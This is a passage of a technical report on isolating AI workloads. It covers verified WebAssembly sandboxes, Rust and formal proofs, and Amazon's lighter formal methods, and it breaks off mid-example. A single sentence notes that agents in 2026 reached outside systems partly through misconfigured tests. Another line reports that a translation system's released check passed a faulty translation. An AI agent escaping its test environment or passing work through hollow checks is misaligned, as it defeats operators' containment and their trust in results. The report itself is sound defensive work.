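Since 2^33 bytes are 8 GiB, the runtime can reserve 8 GiB of addresses starting at B, give the program at most the first 4 GiB and leave the rest unmapped. For example, an index of 4 billion plus an offset of 1 billion gives 5 billion, which is past the first 4 GiB (about 4.29 billion bytes) but still inside the reservation, so the processor stops the program. The code needs no bounds check, and the unmapped part takes up no physical memory.

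This argument covers only where an access starts. An 8-byte write at B + 2^33 − 2 would extend six bytes past the reservation. The processor should stop it because its first two bytes are unmapped, but Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) warn in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* that Arm may not guarantee that the processor does so before writing the other six. Another unmapped page after the reservation removes the problem.

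Programs that need more than 4 GiB of memory can use 64-bit indices, but the runtime can't reserve enough address space to cover every possible 64-bit index, so it has to check bounds. *Cage* (2024) reduces the overhead by moving the checks to memory-tagging hardware on Arm processors.

### Proving the compiler

These arguments depend on the compiler inserting every mask and keeping every index within 32 bits. Bosamiya and colleagues wrote vWasm, a compiler from WebAssembly to x86-64, and proved in F* that its output stays in the sandbox for any input program, however long it runs.

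vWasm's theorem guarantees that a compiled program stays confined to its sandbox, but unlike CompCert's theorem, it doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. Random tests found more than 15 translation errors during development, none of which broke the sandbox. The front end doesn't have to be verified or trusted, because a later, verified pass sandboxes whatever it produces. The trusted computing base includes F*, its SMT solver, the OCaml compiler, the processor model, and the code that prints and assembles the output.

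Programs compiled with vWasm ran 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than those compiled with other WebAssembly compilers. Turning off the sandboxing changed the running time by only 0.2%, so it was not the cause. vWasm has few optimizations, and its developers could add more to the front end without new proofs.

The same team also wrote rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into safe Rust and relies on the Rust compiler for memory safety. It took one person-month to write, compared with two person-years for vWasm, and its output ran only 3% to 26% slower on average than that of three fast runtimes, including Wasmtime. However, users must trust the whole Rust compiler.

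### Checking the machine code

A checker can instead examine the finished binary, whichever compiler produced it. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* ("trust, but verify"), by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, describes VeriWasm, which checks x86-64 code from the Lucet compiler. Lucet optimized programs after inserting safety checks, and a bug in one optimization had let malicious code escape the sandbox.

VeriWasm tracks which registers hold the base address and which hold a value below 2^32. For instance, it marks a register as bounded when an instruction clears the register's upper half. It accepts a load from the base plus a bounded register plus a small constant, but rejects the load if the register could hold a larger value. It also checks accesses to the stack and global variables, and confirms that jumps, calls and returns go only to valid places. A proof in Rocq shows that the checking method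 accepts only safe programs.

VeriWasm checks a program before it runs, so it doesn't slow the program down. In UCSD CNS's *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), two Firefox libraries took less than three minutes each to check, and programs from Fastly's cloud took a median of six and a half minutes.

VeriWasm missed CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape in Lucet and Wasmtime. Bosamiya and colleagues attribute the miss to a mistake in how VeriWasm's specification modelled signed numbers. If the processor extends the 32-bit index 2^32 − 16 to 64 bits as a signed number, the index becomes −16, and the access lands 16 bytes below the base instead of in the guard region.

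Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) makes the checker's job easier by restricting the machine code. It sandboxes native programs for 64-bit Arm processors, and LLVM's documentation says that nearly all existing C, C++ and assembly libraries only need recompiling. In its simplest form, the checker enforces three rules:

- No instruction may change the register that holds the sandbox's base address.
- Only a masking instruction may write to a second reserved register.
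- Every load or store must use that second register as its address.

The full rules also allow access through the stack pointer. The checker accepts or rejects each instruction independently of the instructions around it, so Sotoudeh and Yedidia could verify each one separately. They defined an invariant about the registers and proved that, if it holds before an accepted instruction runs, no access outside the sandbox succeeds and either the program stops or the invariant still holds. By induction, this covers every sequence of accepted instructions.

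The invariant allows the stack pointer to go up to 128 MiB past either end of the sandbox, where 4 GiB of addresses are unmapped. It has to allow this because one instruction can read from the address in the stack pointer and then lower the pointer by 8. If the pointer starts at the sandbox's base, it ends up outside, but the next read through it hits unmapped memory and stops the program.

The invariant took about 20 lines to write. An SMT solver then completed the proof in about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each of LFI's two memory layouts. It found no bugs in the checker, but the work exposed omissions in the written specification, earlier versions of which had allowed instructions that changed registers in unexpected ways. The proof doesn't cover LFI's x86-64 version or its runtime.

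*Lightweight Fault Isolation* (Yedidia, 2024) reports a 7% slowdown on the compatible programs in the SPEC 2017 benchmark suite. The developers later removed some optimizations so that the checker could treat each instruction separately, and say this had little effect on speed.

### Proving the calls to the operating system

A confined program still asks its runtime to open files and connections, usually through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI). A mistake in how the runtime handles these requests can undo the confinement. In *WaVe*, Johnson, Laufer and colleagues found such a mistake in the runtime Wasmer. To delete a directory, Wasmer checked the program's path and translated it to a safe one, but then passed the original path to the operating system, so a sandboxed program could delete directories outside its own folder. Wasmer handled the path correctly in eight other calls.

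The WaVe runtime has proofs for all 45 calls in the version of WASI it implements. The proofs show that memory accesses stay in the sandbox's memory, file accesses stay in its assigned directory, and connections go only to addresses on a fixed list. To check a file path, WaVe first replaces symbolic links with the paths they point to. It then adds 1 for each step into a directory, subtracts 1 for each "..", and rejects the path if the total ever falls below zero. For example, it rejects foo/../../secret because the total goes from 1 to 0 to −1.

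The SMT-based verifier Prusti checks WaVe's code. People still have to trust Prusti, the operating system and 1,357 lines of WaVe's own code, including 43 lines that state the security policy. The proof doesn't cover the loader or multithreaded programs, and another process could defeat the path check by changing the file system between the check and the file access.

In the team's tests, WaVe's calls took on average 2.16 times as long as direct system calls, compared with 2.43 times for Wasmtime. WaVe was slower at opening files but faster at reading and writing, which programs do more often.

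| Tool | Proved property | Main trusted parts | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vWasm | Compiled code stays in its sandbox | F* and its solver, OCaml, processor model, assembler, runtime | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers |
| VeriWasm | Accepted x86-64 code keeps to its memory and valid jump targets | Disassembler, processor model, runtime | No slowdown; minutes of checking |
| LFI's checker | Accepted Arm code can't access memory outside its sandbox | Processor model, SMT solver, runtime | 7% slower |
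| WaVe | System calls respect memory, file and network limits | Prusti, 1,357 lines of code, operating system, loader | Calls about as fast as Wasmtime's |

WaVe's developers suggest combining it with VeriWasm to cover both the program and its system calls. But the latest VeriWasm release listed on Lib.rs is from October 2021, so an operator would probably have to update it first.

### What happened in Wasmtime

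Wasmtime is the production runtime with the closest links to this research. Its main compiler, Cranelift, uses rules to choose machine instructions for each operation. In *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection*, VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) used their tool Crocus to check such rules for 64-bit Arm. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, and found two new ones. In *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025) present a follow-up tool that analyzes chains of rules and so needs fewer handwritten specifications.

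On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times the total for 2025, according to Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). The developers had found 11 of the 12 flaws in a three-week search with language models. Six of the 11 were in Wasmtime's two compilers, and three were in code that converts text between formats. Three could only crash the host, which a proof of memory isolation wouldn't prevent.

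Two of the flaws were critical, but neither allowed an escape under Wasmtime's default settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes a flaw in Cranelift on 64-bit Arm that made some programs access the wrong address. When the correct address would have wrapped round to a small value, the compiled code could reach one much further away. JuliaLang's *Wasmtime* advisory adds that the flaw affects only memories with 64-bit indices and is blocked by Spectre protections, which are on by default. The other critical flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026), requires Winch, a compiler that Wasmtime doesn't use by default.

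The Cranelift flaw was in a part that researchers had already verified. Version 32.0.0 introduced it, but nobody had updated the formal model to match the new rules. When the developers updated it, the verifier found the bug. They now plan to rerun the verification whenever someone changes a rule, which would have caught this bug before release. The Bytecode Alliance still lists Cranelift's code generator as formally verified, although the published proofs cover only its instruction-selection rules.

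### Packages, GPUs and neighbours

Many Python packages, including NumPy, contain compiled C or C++ code, so someone has to build them for WebAssembly before a sandboxed script can import them. Narayan (2023) lists hardware-specific code, such as assembly, and code generated at run time as limitations of WebAssembly sandboxes. LFI accepts assembly but also requires recompilation, so a package that exists only as a binary won't run in either sandbox.

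GPU access is harder still. WaVe implements no WASI calls that give a program access to a GPU. An operator could add a call that multiplies two matrices with a fixed, trusted GPU program. If the operator instead lets sandboxed code submit its own GPU programs, the masks and guard pages don't apply to them, and the attacker can try to exploit driver flaws like those GPUBreach used.

Programs in one process also share an address space and processor state. Narayan notes that Spectre attacks can get past WebAssembly's checks, because the processor may provisionally execute a memory access before it knows whether the check passed. Wasmtime includes defences against these attacks, but vWasm's proof does not cover them. The proof also does not cover denial of service, so the operator has to limit each program's time and memory separately.

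### Harmful actions inside a perfect sandbox

A plug-in that is allowed to read a folder of customer records and connect to one outside server can copy every record to that server. Every proof above still holds, because each memory access stays within bounds, each file path stays in the folder and the server is on the list of allowed servers. The proofs show that the program can act only through its interface, but the operator decides what the interface allows.

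The host can also misuse its own access on the program's behalf. Suppose it offers a call, fetch(url), which downloads a page over the host's network connection. A program could pass the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials, and the host would return the credentials. A rule about the program's own connections wouldn't stop this, because the host opens the connection. Bosamiya and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of attack. The host can prevent it by checking the address inside fetch, including after any redirect. In 2026, agents reached outside systems partly through misconfigured tests, and a memory sandbox wouldn't have prevented that either.

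Operators can reduce these risks by starting a program with no access to files or the network, then adding one permission at a time. A program that needs a single spreadsheet should receive a copy of it in an otherwise empty directory. Network access deserves more caution than file access, because a program with no connection has far fewer ways to pass on what it reads.

### Matching the sandbox to the workload

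WebAssembly works well for short generated scripts if the packages they need are available for it. The operator can compile a Python interpreter to WebAssembly once and pass it each script as data, so a slow compiler or checker is acceptable. rWasm took an average of 137 seconds to compile the benchmark programs, which would be far too long for each new script but not for an interpreter that changes a few times a year. Every script should get a fresh sandbox, and Wasmtime with 32-bit memories and Cranelift on x86-64 is a sensible default. Scripts from different customers should run at least in separate processes, and in separate virtual machines if the data is sensitive.

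Third-party plug-ins are the best fit for the verified tools, because the operator can check a plug-in when its developer uploads it and then run it many times. On Arm machines, LFI has a proved checker and runs code at close to native speed, though the operator still has to trust its runtime. On x86-64, Wasmtime is more practical than the research prototypes if the operator installs updates promptly. The plug-in's interface should offer a few specific calls, such as "return this customer's open orders", instead of general access to files and the network.

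Full development environments need a virtual machine. An agent that installs packages, runs compilers and debuggers, and starts several programs needs most of what Linux offers, and rebuilding that for WebAssembly isn't realistic. A container would run the same software, but a small virtual machine, such as one run by Amazon's Firecracker, also gives each agent its own operating-system kernel. On Graviton5 servers, Amazon's partly verified engine separates whole rented machines from one another. If the agent needs a GPU, the operator should assign a whole one to its virtual machine.

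## Choosing between a memory-safe language and a full proof

Wasmtime is written in Rust, a memory-safe language, but Rust's rules couldn't prevent a flaw in which Wasmtime's compiler generated machine code that accessed the wrong address. A proof can cover such mistakes, but it takes much more work per line of code.

### What Rust's ownership rules exclude

In Rust, each value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references. At any moment, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it, and no reference may outlive the value. The compiler enforces these rules. It rejects this program, for example:

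```
let mut tokens = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &tokens[0];
tokens.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The third line adds a number to the list. If the list's block of memory is full, `push` moves the list to a larger block and frees the old one, which would leave `first` pointing to freed memory. An equivalent C++ program compiles and may print garbage. Rust's compiler rejects the program because `push` has to change the list while `first` is still in use. The rules it enforces here also prevent data races between threads.

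The Rust compiler usually can't determine whether an index is within bounds, so the program checks this as it runs and stops if the check fails. By default, Rust checks ordinary arithmetic for overflow only in debug builds, and in release builds the result wraps around.

Some code can't follow the ownership rules, such as a driver that writes to a hardware register at a fixed address. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) lists five extra operations that Rust permits in blocks marked "unsafe". They include following raw pointers, which might point anywhere, and calling functions marked unsafe. Rust's other rules still apply inside the block. But a mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so a program's memory safety depends on every unsafe block in the program and its libraries being correct.

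Rust's ownership rules don't check whether a program does the right thing. The function equal_early from the section on cryptography would compile in safe Rust and leak the same timing information. The compiler would also accept a job server that, like Ray, doesn't check who submitted a job.

### Android's record

Google's Android team has published the most detailed field data. The team mostly writes new code in Rust and leaves old code in C and C++. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. According to ThreatDown, Google's analysis covers critical and high-severity flaws from Android's security bulletins as well as flaws reported internally. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry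 norm of 70%.

Vander Stoep of Google also compares memory-safety vulnerabilities per line of code. In November 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Google fixed the overflow before any public release.

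The difference is too large to be due to chance, even though the Rust code had only one flaw. If flaws occur at random, finding one is consistent, at the 95% level, with an expected number of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the rate in C and C++. Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines. Even if all the risk were in those lines, their rate would be 5 per million, 200 times lower than in C and C++.

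The age of the code is harder to rule out as an explanation. Researchers have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++ code, so a larger share of the flaws in the newer Rust code may be undiscovered. Google also improved its testing and other defences, so Rust may not explain the whole drop from 223. The share of memory errors can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common. These effects probably don't account for a factor of hundreds, but another project shouldn't expect the same factor.

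The vulnerability figures also do not measure logic errors. The closest measure is how often developers had to withdraw a change, which for medium and large changes happened about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review. This suggests that Rust programmers make fewer mistakes of other kinds too, although developers may have used the two languages for different kinds of component.

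Code that nobody rewrites remains dangerous. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the worst of 216 flaws fixed in November 2026 was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice.

Comparable figures for other large codebases are scarce. CNews' *Создатель Linux Ubuntu подарит миру переводчик с самого главного языка программирования* (2026) reports that Linux stopped treating Rust as experimental in late 2025 and that Microsoft is rewriting a central server component in Rust. These changes show that Rust is being adopted, but they don't show that it has reduced flaws.

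### Verifying the Rust standard library

Nearly every Rust program uses the standard library, and about 10,500 of its functions are unsafe or contain unsafe code. Over the past three years, developers have reported more than 74 bugs in the library that could break Rust's guarantees. A public effort to verify it began in November 2024, with cash rewards for solving specified problems. Cook and colleagues describe the results up to March 2026.

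Contributors aim to prove that functions never trigger undefined behavior, not that they return the right answer. They use the bounded model checkers Kani and ESBMC, the type-based checker Flux, and VeriFast, which uses separation logic. In sixteen months they wrote 725 checks for Kani by hand, but progress stalled, so the team built Autoharness, which generates a check for each suitable function. Each check calls its function with symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values at once, and Kani explores every path the function could take.

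| Kind of function | Number in the library | Verified by Autoharness | Of these, with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | about 7,500 | 806 | 184 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | about 3,000 | 970 | 44 |
| Other safe functions | about 23,500 | 10,194 | 67 |
| All | 33,955 | 11,970 | 295 |

Autoharness covers 35% of the library but only 11% of the unsafe functions, where the risk is concentrated. Of the 806 unsafe functions that passed, 622 had no contract. Cook and colleagues treat these as candidates for human review, because a pass may only mean that Kani doesn't check for the relevant kind of error. Kani doesn't detect data races, for example. Including the handwritten checks, 989 functions (about 3% of the library) have been verified against a contract.

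Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions, which work with many types of data. VeriFast can handle some of these, and one contributor used it to verify 19 of the library's linked-list functions for lists of any length.

The effort has found no new memory-safety vulnerability, but it did find wrong results in some vector operations, functions that lacked an "unsafe" marking, and incorrect safety comments. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests for the lack of vulnerabilities. That explanation is plausible, though the proofs cover little of the code most likely to contain a vulnerability.

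### Proving the core and adding contracts

Asterinas, a Rust kernel that can run Linux programs, confines unsafe code to a small core. The rest of the kernel, including file systems and network code, has to be safe Rust, so mistakes there can't corrupt memory unless the core is also faulty. A proof of the core would therefore protect the whole kernel from memory errors. Atmosphere's developers verified their entire kernel, but Asterinas supports far more existing software.

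So far, the published proofs concern Asterinas's memory-management module, CortenMM. *KVERUS* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a theorem that CortenMM's developers prove with Verus. To reach a range of addresses, the kernel follows a path through its page tables. The theorem is that every table on the path is valid and that the path has 5 − g tables, where g is a level that depends on the range. If g is 3, the path must have two tables, but a function that returned three would still be valid Rust.

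Proofs need regular upkeep. Liu and colleagues report that engineers had to adapt the CortenMM proofs to new versions of Verus eight times in six months. The engineers also had to fix incorrect specifications.

Developers can also add Verus contracts to a few important functions in an ordinary Rust program. In simplified notation, a function that opens a file of model weights might have this contract:

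```
fn open_weights(user: User, model: Model) -> (result: Option<Handle>)
    ensures result.is_some() ==> may_read(user, model)
```

The second line requires the function to return access to the weights only if this user may read this model. If a developer deletes the permission check from the function's body, the program still compiles, but Verus reports an error. The contract doesn't slow the program down because Verus removes it before compilation. But the contract covers only this function, so other code could still open the file directly.

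### Rust in the serving stack

Some parts of the serving stack are already in Rust, and moving the others would bring very different benefits.

| Part | Main language today | Likely benefit of moving to Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's safetensors reader and tokenizers | Rust | Already achieved |
| vLLM's scheduler and request handling | Python | Small, because Python is already memory-safe |
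| PyTorch's core, Triton Inference Server, llama.cpp | C++ | Most memory errors disappear |
| GPU programs | CUDA and Triton | Unclear |
| GPU drivers | C | Most memory errors disappear |

The benefit of a memory-safe language is unclear for GPU programs because thousands of threads often write to different parts of one array, and each thread calculates its own position. Rust's compiler generally can't prove that these positions never overlap, so the programmer has to use unsafe code or a restricted interface.

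Of the twelve flaws reviewed earlier, Rust would have fully stopped only two, both in Triton Inference Server.

Rust GPU drivers are still at an early stage. Vander Stoep says Google is developing one with Arm and Collabora, a software consultancy. Linux developers are also writing Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, but CUDA still requires NVIDIA's own driver. In safe Rust, the oversized message count that GPUBreach used would have failed a bounds check. That might have crashed the driver, and perhaps the host, but this overflow wouldn't have given the attacker control.

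### Translating C automatically

Rewriting millions of lines of code by hand is rarely practical. DARPA's *TRACTOR* describes a research programme to translate C automatically into Rust as good as a skilled developer's. The programme doesn't cover C++ or CUDA, so it is more relevant to drivers and small libraries than to PyTorch.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the programme's tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains that a translation passes if it behaves like the original on a set of test inputs, which doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. The testers also measure how much unsafe code remains, but that number can mislead. One team's tool produced a safe function along with an unsafe wrapper that duplicated all of the function's logic instead of calling it.

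Some teams aim to do more than test the translated code. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a tool for proving that the translation behaves like the original, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) presents a method intended to make the translated code verifiable.

Existing translators give reason for caution. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, retested published output from eleven systems that use language models and found faulty translations from every one. He found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. Defect rates varied widely, from 6 of the 286 files he tested for one system to 48 of 305 functions for another and three of four command-line utilities for a third.

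One of those functions should compute n(2n − 1), which is 15 when n is 3. The Rust version computes n² and returns 9. The system's records show that the translation passed a model checker, but the released check never reached the comparison. It gave the translation the fixed value 12 and the reference copy of the original either 0 or 1.

Google has used AI to replace giflib, a C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust translation. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version runs as fast as the original but that AI translations still need human oversight. Differential fuzzing runs both versions on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Anyone adopting translated code should run this comparison on inputs the translator never used. Android's low flaw rate comes mostly from code people wrote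 in Rust from the start, so translated code may not match it.

### Rewriting widely or proving narrowly

The best argument for rewriting software in a memory-safe language is that it scales. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes automating the work for critical open-source software. At the historical rate for C and C++, Android's 5 million lines of Rust would have contained about 5,000 memory-safety flaws. No proof project has prevented nearly that many. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of 32 deployed verified systems, in which the largest had at most hundreds of thousands of lines and took specialists several years. Rewriting also doesn't require anyone to specify what the program should do, which may be the hardest part of verifying a serving engine.

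A proof is still worth the effort for a component that isolates customers from one another, even if the component is written in Rust. At Android's rate, a 10,000-line isolation component in Rust would contain about 0.002 memory-safety flaws, or 0.05 if all of its code were unsafe and had the higher rate calculated above. Most of the remaining risk is in the logic. Rust's compiler treats a page-table entry as a number, so it can accept code that gives customer A's memory to customer B. One such error could expose every customer on the machine. Amazon considered a proof worthwhile for its isolation engine even though the engine is written in Rust.

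Developers can combine a memory-safe language with a full proof, and Rust makes the proof easier. If a function holds the only reference that can change a value, the verifier doesn't have to check whether other code might change it at the same time.

### A rule for choosing

New low-level code should be written in a memory-safe language by default. A full proof is worth adding when the component has no more than about 10,000 lines, its specification changes at most once or twice a year, and a single flaw could expose model weights or many customers' data. The size limit is a rough guide based on seL4 and SeKVM's core, and better tools may raise it.

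A large component that could do severe damage should be redesigned before anyone tries to prove it correct. Its developers can move the critical checks into a small core and prove that core correct, as Amazon did. If the specification changes every few weeks, contracts on the few stable functions are more realistic than a full proof. Where a flaw would do little damage, Rust and good tests are enough.

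| Component | Size | Specification | Damage from one flaw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for outgoing data | Small | Stable | Loss of the weights | Rust and a full proof |
| GGUF reader | Small | Fairly stable | Control of the serving engine | Generated, verified parser |
| GPU driver | Millions of lines | Changes with the hardware | Control of the host | Isolation now; Rust and a proved message checker later |
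| Serving engine | Large | Changes every few weeks | Loss of weights and prompts | Rust for C++ code that reads requests; isolation for the rest |

An operator that can take on only one project should usually choose a memory-safe rewrite of C or C++ code that reads untrusted data. The exception is when many customers share an isolation component already written in Rust, where a proof would probably add more than further rewriting elsewhere.

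## Using lighter formal methods as cloud providers do

Much of the software that coordinates an AI cluster is too large or changes too often for a full proof, but lighter formal methods can find many errors in its logic with less work. Engineers can check a design before they write the code, compare the code with a much simpler program, or check single functions up to a limit. Amazon Web Services has used such methods since 2011 and has published figures for several systems. Microsoft, whose researchers created the modelling language P, also uses them and has published specifications of its Cosmos DB database in TLA+, another modelling language.

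### Checking a design with TLA+ and P

Engineers use TLA+, a language by Leslie Lamport, to describe a system with sets and logic. They write down its possible states, the steps it can take (including crashes and lost messages) and the properties it must have. Safety properties rule something out, such as losing saved data, while liveness properties require something to happen eventually, such as an answer to every request. A model checker explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If a property fails, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure.

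*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports results for parts of Amazon's file storage (S3), database (DynamoDB), virtual disks (EBS) and an internal lock manager.

| Part | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two errors, then more in proposed optimizations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | One error, then another in the first proposed fix |
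| DynamoDB, replication and membership | 939 | Three errors |
| EBS, volume management | 102 | Three errors |
| Lock manager, data structure | 223 | No error found, one missed |
| Lock manager, replication | 318 | One error; confirmed an optimization |

One DynamoDB error could lose data, but only after a sequence of at least 35 steps, and it had gone unnoticed through design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing. In another case, a bug had surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and the model checker then found the bug in seconds. It also showed that the team's fix, which colleagues had already reviewed, didn't work. The engineers missed the liveness error in the lock manager because they hadn't checked liveness.

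Model checking covers the design but not the code, and Newcombe and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their code matches the design. According to Amazon's 2025 review, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, many engineers struggled with TLA+, so teams increasingly use P, which describes a system as state machines that exchange messages. Since 2023, Amazon has narrowed the gap between design and code with PObserve, which compares logs from tests and live systems with the behavior that the P specification allows. PObserve can detect a deviation only if one occurs and the logs record it.

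Checking a design formally can also help make it faster. Using P and TLA+, Amazon found that its Aurora database could commit a distributed transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two without becoming less safe.

### Comparing S3's storage node with a simple model

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon tests ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on disks. ShardStore keeps its index in a complicated structure on disk. The reference model for the index is a simple table in memory. A test applies the same random operations to both and compares the results. For example, after put(5, A) and put(5, B), the model returns B for get(5), so ShardStore has a bug if it returns A.

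Crashes complicate the comparison because ShardStore may lose very recent writes. Any write that ShardStore has reported as permanent must still be readable after a crash, unless a later write replaced it. The tests insert crashes at random points and check this rule after each restart. Other tools test concurrent operations by trying different orders of the threads' steps.

The reference models have 450 lines, compared with 44,048 for ShardStore itself. Together, the models and test code are about a fifth of ShardStore's size. Bornholt and colleagues contrast this with a verified storage system that needed seven lines of proof per line of code. Two specialists worked full-time on the models and tests for nine months, and a third specialist for three months. Engineers without a background in formal methods have since written or changed 18% of this code.

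The checks caught 16 issues before release, most of which could have lost or corrupted data. Two were mistakes in the reference models, and the other 14 were faults in ShardStore itself. One of those faults occurred only when a crash lost the second of two disk pages and the bytes of a random identifier happened to match a marker, a combination few human testers would have tried.

Amazon runs tens of millions of random test sequences before each release, but these can still miss bugs. In one case, the team tested a new cache at such a large size that the tests rarely reached the code that handles cache misses. A human reviewer found a bug there, and the tests found it too once the team made the cache smaller. Amazon also had no automated check for crashes during simultaneous operations.

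### Bounded checks in Firecracker

Engineers write each check for the bounded model checker Kani as a short program called a harness. Kani replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and adds a check that the loop finishes within that many iterations. It turns the expanded program into a formula that is true only for inputs that break a rule, and a solver looks for such an input. If a loop could run past the limit, Kani reports the result as inconclusive.

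Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Kani* that Firecracker, Amazon's software for running small virtual machines, has 34 harnesses, which take 21 minutes and run on every code change. One of them exposed a rounding error that let a virtual machine exceed its limit on disk and network traffic by up to 0.01%. The error depended on exact timing, so the harness replaced the clock with one that could return any sequence of times that never went backwards. Another harness showed that a guest could crash Firecracker while starting up.

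Claims about such checks can easily become too broad. Amazon's 2025 review says critical properties of Firecracker's device interface hold whatever the guest attempts. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (April 2026) disclosed an out-of-bounds write in an optional part of that interface. The bug could let a guest crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. AWS said none of its own services were affected, but did not say whether any harness covered the faulty code. Users of Firecracker should therefore ask which functions and settings the harnesses cover.

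Kani doesn't support concurrent code, and some short functions are too hard for it. It couldn't check a function for the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers within an hour. With a loop invariant, the check took 0.54 seconds, but the contract now required only that the result be positive, so a function that always returned 1 would also meet it.

Delmas and colleagues used an AI assistant to add contracts to Hifitime, a library for calculating with dates and times, and found six new bugs. One was a sign error that an existing test had treated as correct.

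### Reasoning about access policies with Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for access policies. It allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. An operator might protect model weights like this:

```
permit(principal in Team::"serving",
       action == Action::"read",
       resource in Folder::"weights");

forbid(principal, action,
       resource in Folder::"weights")
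unless { context.attested };
```

The serving team can read the weights only from a machine that has passed attestation. The program that calls Cedar has to check the attestation and give Cedar the result.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of it, for instance that a request is always denied if a "forbid" policy matches it. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 15,693 lines of production code in Rust. The team uses testing rather than proof to check that the two agree. It generates millions of random policies and requests every day and compares the answers.

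Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks policies before use. Random testing found 21 more, 10 by comparing the Rust code with the model and 11 by testing properties such as whether Cedar can print a policy and read it back unchanged. Kani later found a bug that all this testing had missed, which could make a function crash when it searched for certain characters.

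Cedar can also translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. To show that two sets of policies are equivalent, the solver searches for a request that one set allows and the other denies. An operator who rewrites the policies for weights can use the solver to search just for a request that the new policies allow and the old ones deny. If there is none, the change gives nobody new access. The search doesn't check whether the right people are in the serving team.

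Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If someone misspells the attribute as `context.atested` in the policy above, Cedar ignores the "forbid" rule and lets the serving team read the weights from any machine. The validator would catch the misspelling, so operators should reject any policy that hasn't passed it.

AWS already applies Cedar to AI agents. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and, according to AWS, blocks every call that no policy allows. Users can describe a rule in English, and the service translates it into Cedar. AWS says automated reasoning flags policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A translated policy can pass these checks and still differ from what the user meant, so someone should read it. The gateway also can't control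 an agent that has another route to the network.

### How far to trust Amazon's figures

Nearly all of these results come from Amazon engineers, who chose which systems to check and which results to publish. They had no control group, such as a second team given the same time to build the same system with ordinary tests. So the claim that other methods would have missed the DynamoDB error is the engineers' judgement, though the 35-step sequence makes it plausible. Delmas and colleagues acknowledge that the projects in their study mostly chose Kani themselves, which may favour good results.

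The best direct comparison of Kani with fuzzing used one function in Amazon's network library s2n-quic. A fuzzer ran the same test as Kani nearly 17 million times without finding a failure, while Kani found one in 20 seconds. Fuzzing as well as Kani found another bug in the library, and fuzzing took under a minute. These results show that lighter formal methods find real bugs, but not how many failures they prevent in live systems or whether spending the same money on testing would have prevented as many.

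### A checkpoint protocol with two workers

Large training jobs save checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure. Each of the N workers writes its own part, and a coordinator records which checkpoint to restart from. The job must never restart from a checkpoint that some worker hasn't finished writing. A specification of the protocol needs these variables:

- `current` is the checkpoint that the coordinator is waiting for.
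- `done[c]` is the set of workers that have finished writing checkpoint c.
- `count` is the number of "finished" messages since the coordinator moved to the current checkpoint.
- `latest` is the checkpoint from which the job would restart.

The invariant is

done[latest] = {1, …, N}.

Checkpoint 0 is the starting state, which every worker has. Suppose the coordinator adds 1 to `count` for each message. When `count` reaches N, it sets `latest` to `current`, moves to the next checkpoint and resets `count` to 0. Workers send a message again if they don't receive an acknowledgement in time. This design looks reasonable, but it can fail with two workers:

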